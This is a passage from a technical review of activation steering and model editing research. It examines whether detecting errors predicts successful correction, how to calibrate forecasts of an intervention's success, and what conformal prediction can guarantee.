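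Even a perfect forecast of a patch's effect may not predict how well a different kind of edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching meant to find the layers where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied in activations from the run without noise at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability this restored.

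Researchers had used such results to choose where to edit with ROME, a method that replaces a stored fact by changing the weights of one layer. ROME relies on the natural assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, although it isn't an internal intervention in the sense used here because it changes weights.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with ROME's editing success on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

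These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how poorly edits to the last layer work. But the finding also held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

The exception was a task that the researchers designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. A patch seems to help predict the success of another edit mainly when both have the same input and goal. This fits Billa's finding that steering can work poorly at a layer where a classifier recognises the concept.

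## Does detecting an error show that an intervention will fix it?

Many proposals for intervening on a model start with a classifier that detects errors from activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) notes that researchers usually test detection and correction separately, often on different models, and tend to assume that a direction that reveals an error can also repair it. Most evidence from 2026 goes against this assumption. The clearest successes are cases where the classifier identifies the right answer, not just the presence of an error.

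### Need and benefit

An input needs an edit if the unedited model gets it wrong. It benefits if the edit makes the answer right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and an edit fixes 30% of wrong answers but breaks 10% of right ones. Editing every input fixes 60 answers and breaks 80, for a net loss of 20. A detector that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones can help, but only if the flagged errors are fixable:

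| Inputs edited | Wrong answers edited | Fixed | Right answers edited | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 60 | 800 | 80 | −20 |
| Flagged, if the edit fixes 30% of flagged errors | 140 | 42 | 160 | 16 | +26 |
| Flagged, if the edit fixes 10% of flagged errors | 140 | 14 | 160 | 16 | −2 |

The detector is equally accurate in the last two rows. To break even, the edit has to fix more than 16 of the 140 flagged errors, or about 11%. The detector's AUROC does not indicate whether it will.

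Flagged errors could well be harder to fix than others. A detector might be best at recognising questions where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which a steering vector can't supply. In the last row, the edit could still fix 60 errors overall if 46 of them were among the 60 errors that the detector missed.

A perfect need detector would prevent all the harm, since an edit can't break an answer that is already wrong, but at a 30% fix rate it would still leave 140 errors. Training a need detector only requires runs of the unedited model. A benefit predictor also needs runs with the edit, which may be why need detectors are more common. (These sums treat a fix and a break as equally important, which they often aren't.)

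### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that look like good candidates for correction. Liu sampled ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each training question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. If at least six of the ten were correct, Liu labelled any wrong response of more than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of wrong responses are that long, so the label in effect means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. It applies to 31% of the wrong responses.

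A linear probe on the last token of the finished response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. That is only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other", and the probe found just 34% of the overthinking errors. Liu calls the 71.6% "balanced accuracy" in the abstract, but the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 62.3%. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy.

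Liu then tried 29 fixed steering configurations on the test questions, varying the source of the vector, the layers, the strength and the number of directions. None reliably raised accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 points, within the noise, and several configurations lowered accuracy significantly. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine configurations changed accuracy by less than a point.

These averages hide large effects on individual questions. The table includes two of the 29 configurations and two other kinds of edit:

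| Edit | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector for the detected type of error | 32% | 17% | −0.2 |
| Add the component that all error types share | 28% | 34% | −12.1 |
| Erase the overthinking direction | 31% | 21% | −3.6 |
| Learned non-linear edit | 33% | 12% | +2.8 |

All four edits fix about the same share of errors, and they differ mainly in how many right answers they break. Many of the fixes may come simply from disturbing the model, which gives it another try at a question it often gets right. Variation between runs also contributes, since the unedited model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4%.

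The non-linear edit is a small neural network that Liu trained to move the activations of overthinking responses towards the average for correct responses, with a penalty for changing the activations of responses that were already correct. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104 (p = 0.025). The negative conclusion therefore applies only to fixed linear edits, although the gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the range between unedited runs and needs replication. Liu estimates that a single test has about 20% statistical power, so one of the 29 linear configurations could have had a similar benefit that the test missed.

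Liu also reports that the probe's confidence had no correlation with the effect of steering on individual questions (r = −0.002). This is surprisingly low because edits can only help wrong answers and only harm right ones, so any score that detects errors should correlate somewhat with the effect, even if it doesn't indicate which errors are fixable. In the 1,000-input example, the correlation between a flag and the effect (1 for a fix, −1 for a break) is about 0.19. Either the score detected errors poorly on these questions or it measured the type of error instead of its presence, and Liu gives no breakdown that would show which.

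A more direct test used a correctness probe as a gate. At each token, the system steered only if the probe gave the response a low chance of being correct. On 300 questions, steering without the gate lowered accuracy by 8 points, while four gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, none of them significantly. The gate prevented much of the harm but produced no reliable benefit. The probe also worked poorly as a gate because Liu had trained it on finished responses. Partway through a response, it put the chance of a correct response below 50% at over 93% of tokens.

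The correctness probe was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold, which depends only on whether the answer is wrong. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple uncertainty measures. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 5.5 points to 72.3%. An AUROC of 0.610 is still weak, and a majority vote over ten responses reached 72.7% without withholding any answers, though it used ten times the compute.

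### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap between detection and correction. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's own responses identified only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers tried four methods of correcting the misses. One used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, which a user can switch on or off. The table gives the most favourable strength for each of the last two methods:

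| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a vector at layer 22 of Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a vector at layer 23 of Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off random concepts in Steerling fixed 26 misses and broke 29 detections, so the choice of concepts made no clear difference. The sparse-autoencoder edit changed no outputs. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it, but their autoencoder was also poor. It was trained on about 63,000 tokens and had 1,455 features active per token, though the method is meant to use few. The last two methods are almost the same, since both add the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones, although the paper calls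 the first activation patching. At a strength of 1, neither produced a net gain.

The conclusion that the model has "near-perfect" knowledge it fails to use is too strong. The researchers subtract the 45% of hazards detected from the 98.2% AUROC and call the difference a 53-point gap, but a detection rate and an AUROC measure different things. The probe could also do well by recognising where a text came from. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages, so a classifier that only identified the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, which suggests that much of the signal is in the wording.

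Another problem is that the keyword search used to score the responses missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share of hazards counted as detected from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 supposed misses were not misses. An edit that only changed a response's wording could therefore count as a fix.

Basu and colleagues also don't report what steering did to the benign cases. The best edit had a net gain of 15 detected hazards, and false alarms on 7% of the 216 cases that Qwen had correctly classified as benign would cancel that gain. The study is good evidence that these particular edits didn't work well, but weaker evidence about whether the probe's signal could be used to correct errors, because the steering vector at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases.

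### Overlap with the computation the task needs

Liu proposes that the interventions fail because the error direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers. By Liu's measure, only 12% of the overthinking vector's squared length is specific to overthinking, and the other 88% lies along a direction that all three error types share. An edit along this vector therefore moves the shared part √(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.7 times as far as the specific part. If the model uses the shared part to reason, the edit disturbs its reasoning far more than it corrects the error.

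The erasure result supports this. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average in a smaller test. Liu acknowledges that the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning, which would produce the same result.

The comparison with refusal is less convincing. Liu found that the refusal direction, which can be steered, is 99.9% specific by the same measure, and suggested that specificity might predict steerability. But the measure depends only on overlap with the shared error direction, so a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions would also score over 99.9%.

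The most concrete evidence for overlap comes from arithmetic. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. They replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted a direction associated with writing a minus. On determinants of 4×4 matrices, this flipped 35% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong minus signs. It also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs but none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction evidently represents minus signs rather than errors.

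A good need detector would be valuable in this case, because the edit can change a minus to a plus and what's missing is a way to tell when it should. Detection wouldn't help much with another model, Phi-4, because the same kind of edit flipped only 6 of 173 minus signs in faulty determinants. Phi-4's chosen sign led the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits, and about 15 layers contributed to it. An edit can therefore fail because it affects right and wrong answers alike, or because it is too weak to change either.

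In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between correct and wrong reasoning in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Their edit is stronger the further an activation lies from the average for correct reasoning. With a difference-of-means vector, correct reasoning still received 39% as much steering as wrong reasoning. They propose Fisher's linear discriminant instead, which gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each group. For example, if the group averages differ by (2, 1) and the within-group variances are 4 and 0.25, with no correlation between the dimensions, the discriminant's direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which relies mainly on the second dimension, where the groups overlap less.

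Their results don't support their claim that difference-of-means steering does more harm than good. The 39% measures how strongly the edit acts on correct reasoning, not how often it makes a correct answer wrong. When they used the difference-of-means vector in their full method, Qwen3-1.7B still did better than without steering on all five benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, it scored 69.2% without steering, 72.6% with the difference of means and 74.8% with the discriminant. Overlap seems to have reduced the benefit without eliminating it, at least with the method's other safeguards in place.

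### Errors that become visible too late

Errors can also be easier to detect when they are harder to correct. Liu's probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4% at the end of the prompt, compared with 62.3% at the end of the response. The signal mostly appears while the model is writing, when the wrong answer may already be determined.

Wang and colleagues restarted wrong solutions at various points and checked whether at least one of several new continuations reached the right answer. This happened for 62.9% of starting points in the first fifth of a solution but only 24.9% in the last fifth. It happened for 58.3% of starting points where the model was uncertain about its next token, compared with 12.3% where it was confident. A detector that works best on finished or confident errors would therefore tend to flag the ones that are hardest to fix.

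Their method discards an uncertain sentence and has the model write it again with steering. Restricting the edits to uncertain sentences cut token use by about 56% but made little consistent difference to accuracy. On MATH500, editing every sentence gave slightly higher accuracy (75.2% against 74.8%).

### Where steering on the signal worked

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) is the best counterexample to these negative results. Its prompts list six nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 256 distracting tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The system isn't given the correct action word, but uses a probe to predict it from the activations. If the prediction matches the model's answer, the system does nothing. Otherwise, it adds a vector that points from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's prediction.

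Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. The last column of this table gives the result when the researchers supplied the correct answer as the target:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Errors fixed | Right answers kept | Errors fixed with the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
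| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

The last column separates two reasons for failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit nearly always works when it has the right target, so most failures come from the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder, the edit fixes only 18% of errors even with the right target, so a better probe would hardly help. A high fix rate can also produce little net gain when a model is usually right. In Qwen2.5-14B, the edit fixed about half of the errors but broke 6% of the right answers, which cancelled nearly all of the gain.

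Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied the same kind of edit to earlier versions of Pythia-1.4B. The edit lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at training step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training. The early model did respond to edits, since steering toward the correct target fixed 239 of its 298 errors at step 8,000. Steering toward the probe's target fixed only 56. Reporting only those 56 repairs would have made the intervention look useful even though it lowered accuracy overall.

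This approach works better than Liu's, probably because the probe supplies a target answer. Detecting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question still leaves several options, and Liu's fixed vectors push in the same direction whichever one is correct. Ravulapalli and colleagues' vector depends on the answer the probe reads from each prompt.

The same explanation fits *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which steers a model towards or away from calling an external tool such as a search engine. Its probe detects whether a request needs a tool, which is the same as detecting the correct decision. The system adds a vector when the probe gives a high probability that a tool is needed, subtracts it when the probability is low, and otherwise leaves the model alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the F1 score for tool use from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut the rate of unnecessary calls from 15% to 5%.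 Missed calls and unnecessary calls both became rarer, so the edit didn't simply make the model call tools more often.

Steering may not always need a target, since Hedström and colleagues also report gains from steering on a predicted error. When a probe identifies the right answer, a system could often use that answer without steering. So the successes are better evidence that edits can correct errors than that steering is the best way to correct them.

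Steering can also work when the logit lens can't recover the answer from a model's activations, so failing to decode the answer doesn't reliably predict that an edit will fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a particular task, on 12 tasks and six models. In 14 cases, steering worked although the lens failed, and correcting the lens separately for each layer let it recover the answer in only one of them.

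## Can the predicted probabilities be trusted?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked whether forecasts of an intervention's success are calibrated. The nearest evidence comes from probes that forecast other things, such as whether a model will answer correctly. Their probabilities can be accurate on inputs that resemble the training data and badly wrong on other inputs, even when they still rank those inputs usefully.

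### Measuring calibration

Formally, a predictor is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(success | forecast = p) = p

Exact forecasts rarely repeat, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare each bin's average forecast with its observed success rate. A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the average forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it mean that the forecasts were too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

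ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − observed rate|

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each forecast, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a predictor gives 100 edits a 0.8 chance of success, and 60 of them succeed. It gives another 100 edits a 0.3 chance, and 30 succeed. The gaps between the predicted and actual success rates are 0.2 and 0, which average to an ECE of 0.10. The Brier score is (60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8² + 30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²)/200 = 0.245. Changing every 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.225. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC remains 0.65.

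The improvement of 0.02 is best judged against 0.2475, the Brier score of a predictor that gives all 200 edits the overall success rate of 45%. The Brier skill score, which *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses for code, is the percentage by which a predictor's score is lower than this reference. The change raised it from 1% to 9%, so miscalibration had cancelled nearly all the benefit of the ranking.

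The constant forecast of 45% also has an ECE of 0, which is partly why *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats the Brier score as a main measure and ECE as a secondary one. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples. If a bin holds ten edits that each have an 80% chance of success, the observed success rate will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average by chance alone.

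### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration learns a mapping from stated probabilities to better ones. It needs cases with known outcomes that are separate from the training data, where classifiers tend to be overconfident, and from the final test data. The common methods differ in how flexible the mapping is:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by one number.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.
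- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If equal numbers of edits at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 succeed 30%, 20% and 70% of the time, it gives the first two groups 25% and the third 70%.

Temperature scaling can only move all forecasts towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. In the worked example, the best temperature is about 2.1, which turns 0.8 into 0.66 but turns the correct 0.3 into 0.40. Platt scaling with a multiplier of 0.56 and a shift of −0.37 turns 0.8 into 0.6 and leaves 0.3 unchanged, as required. Neither method changes the ranking as long as the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, and it needs the most data because it can fit a step to random fluctuations.

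*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests calibration with little data. Its probes use a model's activations to predict whether a medical statement is correct. The tests covered four models and four writing styles, with 100 statements to fit each calibration mapping and 100 to test it. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341 for the raw probabilities, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, which probably overfitted.

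They count an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration, and only one of the 16 combinations met that threshold after Platt scaling. But with 100 statements in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of nearly 0.1, so Platt scaling may have worked better than they conclude.

### Observing both outcomes

A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If 60% of patients in a randomised trial recover with a drug and 50% recover without it, the trial can't show whether the drug helps 10% and harms nobody or helps 50% and harms 40%.

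Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without an edit. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network's output is deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Comparing the two runs therefore shows the edit's effect on that prompt. Researchers can sort every input into the four transitions described earlier, then train and check separate forecasts of whether the edit will fix a wrong answer and whether it will break a right one. The unedited run adds little computation because every edit under test can share it.

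Random sampling of tokens brings part of the problem back. Each prompt has one probability of success with the edit and another without it. If both are 0.7, the edit doesn't change the chance of success. But suppose a researcher independently samples one response with the edit and one without it. The result will change from wrong to right in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases and from right to wrong in another 21%. The researcher could mistake this for a powerful edit that needs a good gate. To avoid this, researchers can sample several responses of each kind and predict the two success rates, or the gain from one to the other.

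Calibrated forecasts of both rates don't guarantee a calibrated forecast of the gain. In this invented example, the two groups of prompts are equally large:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, unedited | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| True success rate, edited | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| True gain | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Forecast, unedited | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Forecast, edited | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forecast gain | −0.1 | +0.3 |

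Both forecasts are calibrated, since prompts given a probability of 0.6 succeed 60% of the time overall. But a system that relied on them would not apply the edit to group 1, even though it helps there. A study should therefore also group prompts by forecast gain and compare the forecast gain with the observed gain in each group.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate errors in the forecast from randomness in the outcome. They prove that

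expected Brier score on single responses = average squared error against the true success rates + average variance of the outcomes

A forecast of 0.7 for a prompt with a true rate of 0.7 is perfect but still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

Predicting the success rate, rather than whether one sampled answer is correct, matters most when a system can retry. Yang and colleagues predicted whether at least one of 64 attempts at a maths problem would succeed. For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained to predict the success rate had a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.080 for extrapolating from whether one sampled answer was correct. The two methods were about equally accurate for a single attempt.

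The number of samples per prompt varies. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 per question to estimate accuracy, while the multilingual study discussed below uses five. If the true rate is 70%, the estimate for one prompt has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five samples and 6 with 50. These errors largely cancel within a bin of many prompts, so five samples can be enough to measure calibration.

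### Different success rates in training and use

Calibration fails most simply when edits succeed more or less often in use than they did in training. If successes and failures each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, a shift in log-odds corrects the forecasts, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new success rate − log-odds of the old success rate

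If half of all edits succeeded in the training data but only 20% succeed in use, a forecast of 70% should be lowered to 37%. The label weights in SteerBoost's training create a similar distortion. One can undo it by multiplying each label's score by how common the label is, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme case of miscalibration in probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, one probe still ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its average forecast was 94% when only 13% of the cases were positive, which gave an ECE of 0.81. Choosing a new threshold raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, the same accuracy as answering "not yet" every time.

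### New concepts

A new concept changes the success rate and possibly also what success looks like in the activations. The closest parallel is a change of language. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 maths problems into nine languages and trained probes to forecast, from the end of the prompt, how often a model would answer correctly. Qwen3-4B's success rate ranged from 72% in English to 14.5% in Swahili. The table gives averages over the nine other languages:

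| Probe for Qwen3-4B | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.729 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| Trained on English, then Platt scaling on all ten languages | 0.729 | 0.208 | 0.099 |
| Trained on an equal mix of ten languages | 0.741 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| Trained on the test language | 0.758 | 0.183 | 0.031 |

The English probe kept most of its ability to rank but had four times the calibration error of probes trained on the test language. Platt scaling helped only a little, presumably because one mapping can't correct languages that need different shifts. Training on a mix of languages worked much better with the same number of prompts. For steering, this suggests training on many concepts and checking calibration within each. If half of the edits target a concept where steering succeeds 80% of the time and half target one where it succeeds 20% of the time, a forecast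 of 50% for every edit is calibrated overall but off by 30 points for each concept.

Paganelli and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each question. Recalibrating the English-trained forecasts raised the share of correct answers from 80.8% to 85.0%, but also led the system to choose more expensive models. Recalibration left each forecaster's ranking of the questions unchanged, but it could still improve the results because choosing between models means comparing probabilities from different forecasters. A system that chooses between several edits has to make the same kind of comparison.

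Need detectors can go wrong in a similar way. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that a direction learned from ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages such as Khmer and Yoruba. But harmful prompts had lower scores in these languages, so thresholds from the original languages often worked poorly. One or two labelled prompts of each kind in the new language often improved the threshold.

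A probe's ranking of inputs can get much worse on new data. When Mishra and colleagues applied their medical probes to questions from another exam, the AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Recalibration can adjust such a probe's probabilities to reflect how little it can predict, but it can't restore the ranking.

### Changed strength

A predictor that doesn't account for steering strength will be miscalibrated when the strength changes. In the earlier example, where success rises and then falls with strength, 48% of edits succeed at medium strength and 9.5% at high strength. Shifting the log-odds may not be enough to correct this, because failures change from under-steering to over-steering as the strength rises. A feature that predicts success at one strength, such as a large change along the steering direction, may predict failure at another.

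Edits can also change the activations that a predictor takes as input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) train a toxicity probe at each layer and use its probability as the fraction of the edit to apply there. The probes are trained on unedited activations, but during steering the later probes receive activations that earlier edits have changed. The researchers expect this only to weaken the steering at later layers, and the method does reduce toxicity. However, good calibration on unedited text doesn't show that the probes remain well calibrated during steering.

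### Noisy judge labels

A predictor trained on a judge's labels learns to forecast the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. Where 30% of edits really succeed, it accepts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. A forecast of 41% then has no calibration error against the judge's labels but is 11 points too high. With enough human labels to estimate the judge's two acceptance rates, one can recover the true rate:

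true rate = (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30

A judge's overall agreement with people isn't enough for this correction. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used to identify refusals agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 responses, but it wrongly reported a refusal more often than it missed one. A judge's errors may also depend on steering strength, since half-garbled text is hard to classify, so the human labels should cover every strength.

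### The missing test

Studies that predict intervention success have so far reported measures other than calibration. Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, *Sweep Less, Steer More* reports accuracy and the Matthews coefficient, and Billa reports rank correlations. Some work on steering measures the calibration of the model's own confidence. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) steers models to be less overconfident and finds that a moderate strength usually works best. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses steering to improve the accuracy and calibration of answers. Neither result shows whether anyone can predict when the steering will work.

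The study by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues comes closest, because its probe controls an edit. On 600 new comments, the probe's ECE was between 0.025 and 0.049 for three models, and temperature scaling made little difference. This is impressive for a probe trained on 64 sentences. Reducing each activation to five numbers first may have helped, since it makes overfitting harder. But the researchers pooled the forecasts from all layers, so overconfidence at one layer could offset underconfidence at another. Half of the comments were toxic in both training and testing, so the probe was not tested at a different rate of toxicity. The most important limitation is that the probe forecasts whether text is toxic, and therefore whether an edit is needed, rather than whether the edit will succeed.

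Other probes show that good calibration is possible without retraining the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's verbalized confidence. Probes that detect machine-written text had an ECE of 0.010 or less in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026). Predicting whether an edit will succeed is probably harder than either task, because success also depends on how the edit affects later layers.

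A direct test would not need new methods:

1. Take 500 new prompts, ten concepts and three strengths. Sample five edited responses for each combination and five unedited responses for each prompt. This gives 77,500 responses, about 5% of the number in ASTEER.
2. Have a judge label the responses without knowing which ones were edited, and have people label a random sample at each strength.
3. Split the prompts into sets for training, recalibration and testing, with all responses to a prompt in the same set. Train the predictor without label weights, recalibrate it, and then make no further changes.
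4. For each concept and strength, compare the predictor's Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the success rate in training. A predictor that has only learned which concepts are easy will show no improvement.
5. Draw reliability diagrams for success with the edit, success without it, and the gain. Compute the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.
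6. Repeat the test on concepts and strengths left out of training, first without new labels and then after recalibrating on about 50. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can recover most of the calibration lost when the data change.

A predictor that passes a calibration test may still become miscalibrated in use. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes as they arrive and raises an alarm when the relationship between them changes. Because it detects only changes, a predictor that was miscalibrated from the start would not trigger the alarm.

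## What can conformal prediction guarantee about an intervention?

Conformal prediction can give a system a statistical guarantee about its forecasts even if nobody has checked that their probabilities are calibrated. It turns the output of any predictor, good or bad, into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A 90% guarantee doesn't imply that 90% of the edits the system applies will succeed.

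### From probabilities to sets of outcomes

The standard version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration cases: edits with known outcomes that played no part in training the predictor. For steering, the outcomes can be the three labels that Fan and colleagues use. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Give each calibration case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. A high score means a bad forecast.
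2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Here are two new inputs:

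| Input | Under-steered | Successful | Over-steered | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Successful |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under-steered or successful |

A system that edits only when the set contains "successful" and nothing else would edit input 1 and withhold the edit from input 2.

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This happens exactly when it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set contains the true outcome 90% of the time. With eight calibration cases, the cutoff would have rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to keep all three labels.

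The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. For example, the label weights that distort SteerBoost's probabilities would distort the calibration scores in the same way, and the threshold would adjust. But a bad predictor produces larger sets. If it gives every label a probability of one third, every set contains all three labels, so the sets are always right but never lead to an edit.

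Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. It fails if the system later uses a different steering strength, steers towards a new concept or receives a different kind of prompt. It can also fail within a dataset. For example, ASTEER's responses come from only 50 prompts, and 99 calibration cases from three of them are not exchangeable with a case from a fourth. Choosing one case at random from each prompt would avoid this, but would leave only 50 calibration cases.

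### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees average (or marginal) coverage, where coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true outcome. A 90% guarantee can therefore hold when half of the inputs involve an easy concept with 98% coverage and the other half a hard one with 82%. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

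An overseer would like 90% coverage for the specific prompt in front of it, which is called conditional coverage. No method can guarantee this exactly without further assumptions. Usually nobody has tested that prompt before, and unless we assume something like "similar prompts have similar outcomes", the calibration data can't rule out that it behaves differently from all the others. To guarantee 90% coverage in every such case, a method would have to include each label in its set at least 90% of the time, whatever the predictor's output, which would make the sets useless. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) consider an average guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context.

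A compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups by computing a separate threshold for each concept. This would correct the uneven coverage in the example (98% and 82%). It requires more data, since 99 calibration cases for each of ASTEER's 150 concepts comes to 14,850, and it gives no guarantee for a concept that has no calibration cases.

### Coverage is not precision

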